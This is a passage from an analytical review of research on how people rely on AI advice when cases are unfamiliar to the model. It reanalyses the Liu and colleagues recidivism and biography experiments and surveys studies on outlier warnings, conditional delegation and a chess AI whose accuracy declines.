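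The changes in human accuracy are less certain in COMPAS and BIOS than in ICPSR. In ICPSR, every group except Interactive/None was significantly less accurate on younger defendants. In COMPAS and BIOS, only the None/None group showed a significant difference between familiar and unfamiliar cases. If short biographies were easier for people, the Static/None and Interactive/None groups should probably have shown a difference too, since they also decided without advice. The None/None difference may depend on having had so little training, since that group saw only two examples, or it may partly be chance.

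### The teams compared with the AI

On ID cases, every group in every task was significantly less accurate than the AI. This was expected, since earlier experiments with random splits had usually found the same.

On OOD cases, the groups came closer to the AI's accuracy but never significantly exceeded it. In BIOS, all six were still significantly less accurate than the AI. Four groups in ICPSR and one in COMPAS were slightly more accurate than the AI, but none of these differences was significant. Only two of those five groups, Static/Static and Interactive/Static in ICPSR, could see the AI's predictions while deciding. The Interactive/None group had the best result in ICPSR and the only positive one in COMPAS. Such results compare people working alone with the AI, so they are not evidence of complementary performance.

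The accuracy gain was significantly higher on OOD cases than on ID cases for all six groups in BIOS and for all except Static/None in ICPSR. For COMPAS, the paper's text reports a significant difference (p < 0.001) in all six groups, but the figure caption excludes None/None. This discrepancy matters because the None/None group had no contact with the AI, so its accuracy gain is the human-AI gap. The group made 2,160 judgements each on ID and OOD cases, so a change of 3.9 points has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. That would not usually give p < 0.001, so the caption is probably more accurate.

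### The teams compared with people alone

Whether the advice helped depended on the task. In BIOS, the advised groups were significantly more accurate than the unadvised groups on long biographies. They were also more accurate on short ones, though the difference between Interactive/Static and None/None was no longer significant. The AI's accuracy had fallen by 7.5 points, but its advice was still useful, presumably because it was still 8.2 points more accurate than people.

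In ICPSR and COMPAS, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups on either kind of case. The advice didn't help with younger defendants, which is unsurprising because the AI was barely better than guessing. But it didn't measurably help with older defendants either, although the AI was 7.5 points more accurate than people in one task and 5.5 in the other. The experiment therefore can't show that a shift removes the benefit of assistance in these tasks, because there was no clear benefit before the shift. A benefit of two or three points could have gone undetected with groups of this size.

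### Agreement with the AI's predictions

Liu and colleagues also measured how often people gave the same answer as the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. For the advised groups, agreement with wrong predictions is overreliance, and disagreement with right ones is the rejection rate. In the recidivism tasks, which have only two possible answers, disagreement with wrong predictions is the correction rate. This isn't true in BIOS, because a person can reject the AI's wrong profession and still choose another wrong one.

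| Agreement on OOD cases compared with ID cases | ICPSR | COMPAS | BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | Lower in all six groups | Lower in four groups | Higher in one group |
| Right predictions | Lower in five groups | No significant difference | Higher in five groups |
| Wrong predictions | Lower in all six groups | Lower in three groups | Different in one group |

The table counts only significant differences. Overall agreement was about ten points lower for younger defendants in the recidivism tasks, while in BIOS it usually changed by less than two points.

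In ICPSR, people came closer to the AI on OOD cases because they gave its wrong answers less often, even though they also gave its right answers less often. In BIOS, they came closer because they gave its right answers more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that people felt less sure of themselves with very short biographies and so deferred to the AI. This explanation fits the Static/Static group, the only one whose overall agreement with the AI rose significantly. But the None/None group had no AI to defer to, and they also gave its right answers more often on short biographies because they were right more often.

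### Whether people spotted the AI's errors

For the recidivism tasks, Liu and colleagues infer that people were better at detecting the AI's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. This is hard to believe because in ICPSR the None/None group, which never saw a prediction or an explanation, also gave the AI's wrong answers less often for younger defendants. These people were only judging defendants, and their own errors matched the model's less often. In COMPAS, two of the three groups whose agreement with wrong predictions fell significantly also received no AI advice.

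Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. The earlier formula for team accuracy also applies to unaided people when there are only two answers, if r and u are the shares of the AI's wrong and right predictions that they disagree with. If the AI is right half the time, the formula becomes

human accuracy = ½ + ½(r − u).

If an AI is right half the time, anyone who does better than guessing must disagree with its wrong predictions more often than with its right ones, even without seeing them. In ICPSR, the AI scored 55.0% on younger defendants and unaided people scored 55.9%, which is possible only if people disagreed with a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the right ones. On older defendants, the AI scored 68.4% and people 60.9%, which is consistent with people disagreeing with about 20% of both right and wrong predictions. People can therefore appear to have become better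 at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones only because its accuracy has fallen towards 50%.

Most of the shrinking of the gap could have happened without any change in people's behaviour. Suppose unaided people in ICPSR had disagreed with a fifth of the AI's correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones, for both younger and older defendants. The gap would still have moved from −7.5 to −2.0, because more of the predictions they disagreed with would have been wrong. The remaining three points or so, up to the observed +0.9, reflect a change in how human and AI judgements overlapped.

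A fairer test of error detection would compare how much agreement with wrong predictions fell in the advised groups and in the None/None group. If advised people were spotting errors, their agreement should fall further. Liu and colleagues tested each group's change separately and don't report this comparison. The COMPAS results are weak evidence of the opposite. Overall agreement fell significantly in all three unadvised groups but in only one advised group, though a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another don't establish that the groups differ.

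Comparing advised and unadvised people on the same OOD cases gives a clearer answer, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to groups. In BIOS, all three advised groups gave the AI's wrong answers significantly more often than the unadvised groups. In ICPSR, all three advised groups did so more often than the None/None and Interactive/None groups. In COMPAS, the Static/Static and Interactive/Interactive groups did so more often than all three unadvised groups. Seeing the advice therefore caused people to repeat some of the AI's errors on unfamiliar cases in every task, though in BIOS the gains from correct advice outweighed these errors.

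Comments from a pilot study also suggest that people weren't looking for unfamiliar cases. Fifteen university students thought aloud as they judged ICPSR and BIOS cases, and they tended to reject a prediction when its explanation went against their intuitions. One asked why the model associated violent offences with complying with the terms of release, and thought it should be the other way round. Liu and colleagues suggest that people accused of serious crimes may behave more carefully before trial. Someone who rejects advice because the explanation seems counterintuitive would do so whatever the defendant's age.

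For COMPAS, the caption again contradicts the text. According to the text, every group except Static/Static and Interactive/Interactive agreed with right predictions significantly more often than with wrong ones on OOD cases, but the caption lists None/None as the only exception. They differ on three of the six groups, including two of the three advised ones. *Empowering Humans with Machines* (Liu, 2024), a doctoral dissertation by the study's first author, reprints the experiment with both captions unchanged.

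### Interactive explanations

People who could experiment with the AI's predictions were no more accurate than people who saw static explanations, and no less likely to follow wrong advice. In ICPSR, the Interactive/Interactive group agreed with wrong predictions more often than any other group, on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Yet in the recidivism tasks, people with interactive explanations were more likely to call the AI's help useful.

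The interactive groups also named different attributes as important to their decisions. In ICPSR, they chose age and type of offence more often and prior convictions less often. In COMPAS, they chose race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that the tool may have reinforced existing biases. The tool drew attention to age, the attribute that made some ICPSR cases unfamiliar, but people don't seem to have used it to work out where the model would fail.

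*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result with different interfaces. In one condition, people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. In another, they followed correct advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%). Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

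### How the choice of cases enlarged the AI's drop

Liu and colleagues wanted a large difference in AI accuracy between the two kinds of case, so that any change in people's behaviour would be easier to see. They therefore compared several ways of dividing the bins and kept the one with the largest drop in accuracy. In ICPSR, for example, they could have trained the model only on people aged 25 to 36 and treated both younger and older defendants as OOD. They then drew the pools of 180 cases with five different random seeds and kept the draw with the largest drop.

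The second choice, using the seed with the largest drop in the AI's accuracy, probably inflated that drop a good deal. With 180 cases of each kind, the difference between the AI's two accuracy figures has a standard error of about five points in the recidivism tasks and four in BIOS. The largest of five independent draws is on average about 1.2 standard errors above the mean, so picking it would add about five or six points to the drop. The reported drops were 13.4, 9.4 and 7.5 points, so by this rough estimate the choice of seed accounts for a bit under half of the drop in ICPSR and well over half in the other two tasks. The appendix is consistent with this, since the drop in ICPSR was smaller on the full test set than on the chosen cases.

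More participants would not have solved the problem, because they would all have judged the same 360 cases. The small p-values show that people came closer to the AI on those cases, but not how much closer they would come on other young defendants or other short biographies. Selection may also have affected the human figures, because people and the AI often erred on the same defendants. A sample of young defendants that was unusually hard for the AI was probably also harder than average for people.

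The selection also makes the teams' failure to beat the AI more convincing. It made the AI look worse on OOD cases than it would on a typical sample of them, so the AI was easier to beat, and the teams still didn't significantly outperform it.

### What kind of shift and what kind of people

Each task sharply divides familiar from unfamiliar cases on one attribute. In practice the difference is often a matter of degree, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A 24-year-old, for example, differs little from the 25-year-olds a model was trained on. The ICPSR data also exclude the most unusual defendants because, to protect privacy, the researchers kept only people who matched at least two others on every attribute. The OOD cases in ICPSR were therefore young defendants with fairly common records, so the experiment provides little evidence about the highly unusual cases that a human might be expected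 to catch.

Age and text length also changed how hard the cases were for people, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity to the model from the effect of difficulty. Researchers could separate the two by choosing ID and OOD cases on which unaided people are equally accurate, or by training a second model on the younger defendants, so that the older ones become the unfamiliar cases. In the second design, people would judge the same defendants with either model, and only the model's training would differ.

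The participants were crowdworkers rather than judges, and they had at most six training examples. They outperformed guessing on the recidivism tasks, but by only five or six points on younger defendants. A judge who has seen hundreds of 19-year-olds might know things about them that a model trained on older defendants hasn't learned. Liu and colleagues accept that teams of judges and AI might perform differently, but point out that the task is hard for judges too. The models were also simple, and Liu and colleagues expect people to find complex deep learning models even harder to understand.

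### Later evidence

As of December 2026, no one appears to have directly replicated or independently reanalyzed the experiment. Later papers have sometimes overstated its results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites it among studies showing that people with AI can do better than either alone, although none of the experiment's teams significantly outperformed the AI.

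The result for ID cases has held up better, at least as a description of what usually happens in experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up to that review, pooled 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone and found that teams still did worse on average than the better of the human and the AI.

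## Whether people rely less on the model when cases are unfamiliar

A sensible user would rely less on an AI where it is less accurate. In the recidivism tasks of the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answer gave it less often for younger defendants, but so did people who never saw it. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied how people rely on machine-learning models under covariate shift. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), that study found that people relied on the AI more on OOD cases, even though it performed worse on them.

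People may behave this way because they are judging their own ability and not the AI's. If an unfamiliar case is also hard for the person, they have reason to doubt their first answer, while the AI's answer looks the same as usual. Deferring to the AI would be right if the person alone had become less accurate, but under a distribution shift both may have, and the person would need to know whose accuracy had fallen further. Liu and colleagues suggested something similar about short biographies.

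### Agreement and reliance

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Liu and colleagues measured agreement, which includes every case where the person would have given the AI's answer anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a paper about language models, describes two measures that isolate the effect of the advice. Switch fraction is how often people change their initial answer to adopt the AI's. Weight of advice does the same job for numerical answers:

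weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (AI's answer − initial answer).

Someone who first guesses 40, sees the AI's prediction of 60 and settles on 45 has given the advice a weight of 0.25.

Agreement and switching can move in opposite directions, as in these invented figures. They assume that nobody abandons an answer the AI shares.

| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
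| Initial answer matches the AI's | 70% | 55% |
| Person switches after a mismatch | 30% | 40% |
| Final answer matches the AI's | 79% | 73% |

In this example, people switch to the AI's answer more readily on unfamiliar cases, but their final answers agree with it less often because their initial answers disagreed with it more often. A researcher would therefore conclude that reliance fell if they measured agreement, but that it rose if they measured switching.

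Neither measure shows whether people switched on the right cases. To assess that, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, also used two measures limited to disagreements in which either the person's first answer or the AI's is correct. The first is how often people adopt the AI's answer when it is correct, and the second is how often they keep their own answer when it is correct. A shift that makes the AI worse produces more disagreements in which the person is right, so the second measure matters more on unfamiliar cases.

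These measures suit an AI that returns a label or a number. Most studies of reliance on AI, which became common around 2020, used models that predict a label. People often consult a language model before forming their own answer, which leaves no initial answer from which to measure a switch.

### Correcting every prediction by a similar amount

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Warnings and Endorsements*, studied numerical predictions, which people can adjust a little or a lot. They call a case an inlier if it is representative of the training data and an outlier if it isn't. People should usually adjust the AI's predictions more on outliers than on inliers, because the AI may err when it extrapolates. They hypothesized that people adjust naively, by amounts too similar for the two kinds of case.

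Suppose a model's delivery time predictions are 2 minutes too low on ordinary routes and 10 minutes too low on routes longer than any in its training data. The best correction adds 2 minutes to the first kind and 10 to the second. A dispatcher who adds 6 minutes to every prediction is always 4 minutes away from the best prediction. If half the routes are long, adding 3 or 9 minutes to every prediction also gives an average deviation of 4 minutes, because getting closer on one kind of route means getting equally further away on the other. The dispatcher can do better only by correcting the two kinds of route differently.

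In the first online experiment, some participants saw a mixture of inliers and outliers, and others saw only inliers or only outliers. The final predictions of participants who saw the mixture were 143% to 176% further from the optimal prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind of case.

People who saw only outliers came much closer to the optimal predictions than people who also saw ordinary cases. They could correct a badly extrapolating model when every case needed a similar correction, but people who saw both kinds of case did not vary the correction enough. An experiment that tests people only on unfamiliar cases may therefore overstate how well they would cope with a shift at work, where unfamiliar cases are mixed with ordinary ones.

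The average deviation also depends on the proportion of outliers. If only one route in ten is long, a dispatcher who always adds 2 minutes has an average deviation of just 0.8 minutes, even though the predictions for long routes are still 8 minutes too low. A manager who monitored only the average would have little reason to suspect a problem.

### What people use to judge the AI

Users often receive one accuracy figure, measured on held-out data from the training distribution. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments on how laypeople respond to such a figure. They measured trust by asking people about it and counting how often people revised their predictions to match the model's. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed in practice affected trust, and the observed accuracy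 could change the effect of the stated figure.

The experiments suggest how misplaced reliance could persist after a distribution shift, although they didn't involve one. A user who has read that a model is 85% accurate may apply that figure to a group of cases on which the model is 60% accurate. Experience could correct the mistake, but when outcomes arrive late or never, the user may have only the stated figure for judging the model's accuracy.

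Explaining the figure better doesn't seem to solve this. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested analogies meant to help people understand an AI's stated accuracy. According to slides from a talk at the Origen Workshop, the analogies didn't help, and performance figures don't help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. As one would expect, a single number can make people more or less willing to follow the AI in general, but it doesn't show them which cases to doubt.

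When people have no accuracy figure for a model, they seem to judge it by how well it agrees with their own opinions. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked crowdworkers to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants saw 22 facts about the pair, such as their ages and how attractive the person found the date. They made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then made a final one.

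An earlier pilot with 315 people had shown which of 214 such cases people felt sure about. The first 20 of the experiment's 30 cases came from the ones people felt sure about, and at least 80% of pilot participants had given the same answer on each. Lu and Yin then built three models, which agreed with that majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the 20 cases. They used the last ten cases, which were the same for everyone, to measure how willing people were to follow the model. Participants received no feedback on the model's performance.

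People's reliance on the model depended significantly on how often it had agreed with them when they felt confident. In some of the cases where people felt confident, the majority answer was wrong, so people could come to trust a model because it made the same mistakes they did. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. Reliance then depended mostly on that figure and little on earlier agreement.

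Agreement is a reasonable clue to a shift when people are themselves accurate. With two possible answers and independent errors, a person with accuracy h and an AI with accuracy a agree on a share

ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

of cases. If h is 0.90 and the AI's accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.60, agreement falls from 78% to 58%, which an attentive person might notice. If h is 0.55, roughly what unaided people scored on young defendants, the same decline in the AI lowers agreement only from 53.5% to 51%. Nobody would notice that. If the shift leads people and the AI into the same errors, agreement could even rise as both get worse.

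The accuracy figure in the second experiment was correct for the cases people had just seen. If an out-of-date figure has the same effect, a doctor who keeps disagreeing with a model may overlook those disagreements because the supplier reports 90% accuracy in its documentation. The disagreements might be the only early sign that the model doesn't suit the new patients.

Lu and Yin's third experiment showed that people's reliance on a model depended on more than how often it agreed with them. Disagreements on cases where people felt confident reduced their reliance if the model had otherwise agreed with them mainly on such cases, but made no difference if it had agreed mainly on cases they were unsure of.

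### Learning where the AI fails

People can also learn from experience which kinds of case an AI gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (not the 2025 paper of the same title), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn what they call an AI's error boundary, the division between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. In their game, objects pass along an assembly line, and an AI named Marvin recommends whether to call each one defective. The player can accept the recommendation, which earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if Marvin is wrong, or press a button to have the answer computed, which earns nothing. Accepting makes money on average only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

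Players couldn't learn to spot defects, because the rule for what counted as defective was random. They could only learn where Marvin failed, and they received feedback after every choice. Their results gradually approached those of a perfect player. For example, one worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then accepted bad advice on small blue ones, and only around the 45th round settled on the rule that Marvin was unreliable on small circles of any colour.

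Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Players earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of two attributes than when it failed on either of two such combinations, and they generally did worse when objects had more visible attributes. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude careless participants. Some of those people may have been slow learners, so ordinary users could take longer to learn the boundaries than the results suggest.

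Someone who has learned where an AI fails on familiar cases has had no chance to learn where it fails on unfamiliar ones. They may overlook a new problem or apply a rule that no longer holds. The age split used by Liu and colleagues shows that even a problem that is simple to describe can be hard to learn. The AI was wrong on 45% of defendants under 25 and on nearly a third of older ones. With error rates that close, a judge would need to see about 100 outcomes from each age group before the difference reached two standard errors.

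Making the model easy to inspect doesn't necessarily help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. They were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

### Warning people about outliers

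If people mainly have trouble recognizing which predictions need a large correction, the software can flag those predictions. In their second experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested a warning that appears when a case's values make it an outlier and an endorsement that appears for inliers. The warning reduced people's average deviation from the optimal prediction by 35%, the endorsement by 28%, and the two together by 49%.

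An endorsement helps even though it appears only on the cases the AI handles well. Someone who makes similar corrections everywhere is probably correcting inliers too much and outliers too little. An endorsement shows them which predictions are good enough to leave alone, and they may also take its absence as a hint that a case is unusual.

The two interventions together remove about half of the deviation from the optimum. If people in the second experiment started about as far from the optimum as those who saw mixed cases in the first, they would have ended roughly 25% to 40% further from it than people who saw only one kind of case. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two experiments.

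Labels of this kind work best when inliers and outliers are clearly separated. A warning on a case just past the boundary, such as the 24-year-old defendant, could lead people to correct more than necessary. The third experiment therefore included "fringeliers", cases with values only slightly outside the range of the training data. Warnings and endorsements were robust to their presence.

Of the remedies tested so far, this one has some of the best evidence that it improves people's decisions as well as changing how much they rely on the AI. But everyone in the comparison had the AI's predictions, so the percentages don't measure the value of assistance or show whether people would have done better on outliers by ignoring the AI.

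A warning also requires software that can recognise an outlier. This is simple when the inputs are a few numbers with known ranges, but a photograph or a recording has no such ranges to check.

### Showing people how unfamiliar a case is

Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested publicly available health models for conditions including skin cancer and Parkinson's disease. The models took images, sound recordings or motion data as inputs, and they gave unreasonable predictions on out-of-distribution data.

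One of the detection methods uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the centre of the training data while allowing for how widely the data spread in each direction. If x is the list of features a network extracts from the case, μ is the average list in the training data and Σ describes how the features vary together, then

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

A value far from a feature's average counts more if that feature varied little in training. The other method uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly features occur together inside the network. A case looks suspicious if its combinations of features fall outside the usual pattern. Both methods detected OOD data with high accuracy.

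Park and colleagues then turned the result into a confidence score for users. In their user study, the score helped participants trust high-scoring results and disregard low-scoring ones when making a medical decision. Participants' reliance changed in the intended direction, but whether this makes decisions more accurate depends on whether the AI or the person is more accurate on the low-scoring cases.

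This kind of detector measures novelty, but a model can be right about a novel case. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, users who ignored the AI on every short biography would have given up advice that was eight points more accurate than their own judgments. A low score justifies discounting the AI only if the AI's accuracy on such cases has fallen below the break-even point.

Scores based on the AI's own uncertainty have a different limitation. The Origen Workshop slides note that showing uncertainty helps people rely on the AI more when it is likely to be correct, but that the improvement is small when people and the AI are unsure about the same cases, which happens often. For example, a doctor who is already unsure about a scan gains little from learning that the model is unsure too.

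Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, tested whether people respond differently when a low-confidence error comes from outside the model's training categories. In each of five rounds, 130 participants had 18 seconds to check a model's labels for 15 animal pictures and correct the wrong ones. They had been told that the model could classify only cats and dogs. Each round had five errors, all marked as low-confidence by a yellow border. The errors were mislabelled cats and dogs for half of the participants, and squirrels and other small mammals labelled as cats or dogs for the rest.

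People who saw the squirrels, which were understandable failures, said they understood better how the model worked. They corrected errors faster but corrected fewer of them, and they were no more willing to rely on the model. The difference in reported understanding was only just significant (p = 0.039), and participants had little more than a second per picture, so the finding may not apply to someone reading a scan.

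### Practising on the AI's mistakes

Training could make people more critical of an AI before they meet unfamiliar cases. He and colleagues tried this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. Participants made an initial judgement, saw the AI's advice with the ten most influential words or word fragments highlighted, and then made a final one.

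The training was a debugging exercise with eight reviews. Participants said whether the AI's advice was correct, adjusted any highlights they thought were misleading, and then saw what they had missed. In a balanced design, the AI was wrong on four reviews and the highlights were unhelpful on four. Three groups did the exercise, one in random order, one starting with the AI's best performances, and one starting with its worst. A fourth group did no exercise. In the main task, the AI was right on 80% of reviews.

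The exercise was meant to make people's estimates of the AI's accuracy more realistic and their reliance on it more appropriate, but it did neither. People relied on the AI less, and those who saw its weaknesses early tended to underestimate it.

The fall in reliance is easy to understand, since the AI was right only half the time in practice and participants had no other figure to go on. But if distrust raises both the correction rate and the rejection rate by 10 points, a team whose AI is 80% accurate loses six points of accuracy.

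The main task used reviews from the same dataset, so the study tested general caution rather than how people handle OOD cases. It still shows that people can carry an impression of an AI from one set of cases to another where it performs differently. Participants' impression was too unfavourable, but in deployment people would more often think too highly of a model, because they usually get to know it on the kind of case it was built for.

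### Deciding in advance where to trust the model

Lai and colleagues used conditional delegation, in which people decide before deployment which kinds of case the AI can handle, and the AI then acts only on those. Unlike in a usual human-AI team, nobody reviews each recommendation. The method is meant for large numbers of minor decisions, such as which comments on a website to report as toxic.

A moderator searches for comments containing a particular word, looks at how the model labels them and decides whether to trust the model on such comments. If the moderator trusts it, the word becomes a rule. After deployment, the system reports a comment only if it contains one of the chosen words and the model predicts that it is toxic. Many moderators already use rules that act on a word alone, which catch friendly swearing along with abuse.

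The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic. Coverage, the amount of toxic material the system finds, also matters. Suppose 1,000 comments contain the chosen words and half are toxic.

| | Toxic comments reported | Harmless comments reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Words plus a good model | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Words plus a model weakened by a shift | 300 | 200 | 60% |

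In these invented figures, even the weakened model improves precision, but it misses 200 toxic comments that the word list alone would have caught. With the same word list, adding a model improves precision whenever the model flags a larger share of the toxic comments than of the harmless ones.

Lai and colleagues tested the method with 240 crowdworkers and two datasets, one representing a model trained on the community's own comments (in-distribution) and the other a model trained on different data (out-of-distribution). In both cases, people's rules made the model more precise than it was alone. The in-distribution model was already better than manual rules, and combining it with people's rules outperformed both, achieving complementary performance. With the out-of-distribution model, the combination did not outperform manual rules.

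Given the arithmetic above, a weaker model alone can't easily explain that failure in terms of precision. People may have chosen worse words when they could see the model's predictions, or the model may have been close to useless on comments containing the words they chose. If we also consider coverage, the toxic comments the model missed may have outweighed any gain in precision. Lai and colleagues had expected trustworthy regions to be harder to find for an OOD model because its behaviour is more likely to depend on spurious patterns. The two situations also used different comments, so the words in one dataset may have been better guides to toxicity than those in the other.

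Conditional delegation addresses one cause of misplaced reliance, which is assuming that an accuracy figure from elsewhere still applies. Moderators see how the model behaves on their own community's comments before they trust it. They don't need a labelled test set, because they can judge for themselves whether a comment is toxic. This would be harder with defendants, because nobody can tell from a written profile how a defendant will later behave.

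When the researchers let a version of their model report comments on a Reddit forum without such rules, it produced so many false alarms that the moderators asked them to shut it down.

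## Experiments that lower the quality of AI advice directly

Unfamiliar cases can be harder for people as well as for the AI, so a fall in team accuracy doesn't show the effect of bad advice alone. Some researchers avoid this by keeping the cases comparable and changing the advice. They replace correct recommendations with wrong ones, or choose cases the AI gets wrong and compare people's answers with and without its advice. In the notation used earlier, a falls while the accuracy of people alone stays the same, so any change in the team's results must come from the advice and how people handle it.

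The drawback is that the cases look ordinary, so people can catch a wrong recommendation only if they know the answer themselves or have noticed the AI's recent mistakes. An out-of-distribution case can look unusual, which gives people a reason to doubt the AI. For example, a judge might hesitate over a prediction for a 19-year-old because the defendant is unusually young.

### A chess AI that gets worse partway through

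The clearest example is a chess experiment with 100 participants and 30 puzzles, described in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). In each puzzle, participants chose what they thought was the best next move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned how good that move was. They then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. The AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

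The change came after puzzle 20. Shaoshan Liu (not the Liu who led the experiment with young defendants) reanalysed the data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026). In the group whose AI got worse, final moves changed as follows.

| Puzzles | AI accuracy | Good final moves | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% | −10.4 |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% | +0.8 |
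| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% | +12.8 |

The right-hand column assumes that the AI's accuracy was exactly 80% or 20% within each block. Participants' first moves, which they made before seeing the AI's suggestion, showed no matching drop. The change in these moves after puzzle 20 did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.67), so a loss of chess skill in one group doesn't explain the drop.

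The collapse could also have happened without any change in how people treated the advice. If they had rejected 14% of the good suggestions and corrected 5% of the bad ones throughout, the formula for team accuracy would give both 69.6% and 20.8%. When people rarely overrule an AI, their accuracy stays close to the AI's, whether its advice is good or bad.

People's behaviour probably changed over the last five puzzles. Performance rose by 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 19 points. If people kept rejecting 14% of the good suggestions, they must have been correcting about 20% of the bad ones by then.

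The accuracy gain over the AI rose throughout, from minus ten points to nearly 13, while the players' results fell by more than half. The reanalysis doesn't give the accuracy of the first moves, so the value of assistance is unknown. If people alone found a good move on a quarter of the puzzles, the bad AI lowered their accuracy by about four points at first and then raised it slightly. If they found one on half the puzzles, it lowered their accuracy by 29 points at first and 17 later.

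In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that people's decisions to accept or reject a suggestion depended on their confidence in themselves, not in the AI. People often blamed themselves for bad results the AI had caused, which helps explain why they didn't stop relying on it sooner. Someone who follows a bad suggestion and learns that the move was poor may conclude that they are bad at chess, which makes the next suggestion harder to refuse.

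Unlike most users of AI advice, these players learned the quality of every move immediately. In court, where outcomes take months or years, recovery would presumably be slower, if it happened at all.

### How the Resilience Stress Test scores a decline

Shaoshan Liu proposes a general way to score such a decline, the Resilience Stress Test. It compares people's performance after the advice gets worse with their performance before. Let q₀ be performance before the change and q(t) performance at time t after it. Normalised performance is

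p(t) = q(t) / q₀.

The maximum degradation D is 1 minus the lowest value of p(t). The accumulated loss L is the average shortfall, 1 − p(t), over the whole observation period, with any time above the baseline counted as zero. The summary score is

FR = 1 − L,

which is 1 if performance never falls below the baseline and 0 if it drops to nothing and stays there. A brief dip and a lasting collapse can have the same D, but the lasting collapse has a lower FR.

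In the chess experiment, p was 0.208/0.696 = 0.30 in the first five puzzles after the change and 0.328/0.696 = 0.47 in the next five. D is therefore 0.70, and the shortfalls of 0.70 and 0.53 average about 0.615, so FR is 0.385. Of the 48 participants whose baselines were high enough for individual scores, only four (8.3%) returned to at least 90% of their baseline in the final five puzzles. This figure is crude because each person's score over five puzzles can change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

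The score depends on which earlier puzzles serve as the baseline. With puzzles 1–20 instead of 11–20, FR rises to 0.443. This implies that participants made good final moves on about 61% of the first 20 puzzles, and therefore on only about 51% of the first ten. The first ten puzzles may have been harder, or participants may have learned to use the AI better. That improvement would make the later decline look worse.

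A more serious problem is that FR can favour people who never benefited from the AI. Take two invented players:

| | Good AI | Bad AI | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |
| Uses the AI | 75% | 45% | 0.60 |

The second player does better in both periods but has the lower score. Shaoshan Liu recognises that ignoring all advice can look like resilience, and recommends reporting the benefit of good advice alongside the score. The test can also use unaided performance as the baseline, which would bring the score much closer to measuring the value of assistance. If unaided performance were 40%, neither player would show a loss.

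### Individual wrong recommendations

Many experiments have no moment when the AI gets worse, but mix a few wrong recommendations among the right ones. For these, Shaoshan Liu uses only the cases with wrong advice and calculates

- B⁻, the accuracy of people's first answers, before the advice;
- CP⁻, the accuracy of their final answers, after the advice;
- Δ⁻ = CP⁻ − B⁻, the change.

CP⁻ is the correction rate defined earlier. Δ⁻ is similar to the value of assistance on cases where the AI is wrong, but it compares people with their own first answers instead of with a separate group that worked alone. The reanalysis covers three public datasets of this kind.

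| Task | Participants | Before advice | After advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art judgements | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 |
| Trip planning | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% | −1.6 |

In the art and dermatology studies, people judged 24 cases, and the AI was wrong on five. The art participants were not experts, while the dermatology participants averaged 15.5 years' experience in the field. The dermatology group lost less, but the tasks also differed, so expertise may not be the reason.

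The dermatology participants seem to have discounted the AI's advice in general, so their smaller loss isn't a sign that they were better at recognising bad advice. When their first answer was correct and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85% of the time, compared with 67% for art. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they adopted the AI's answer only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for art.

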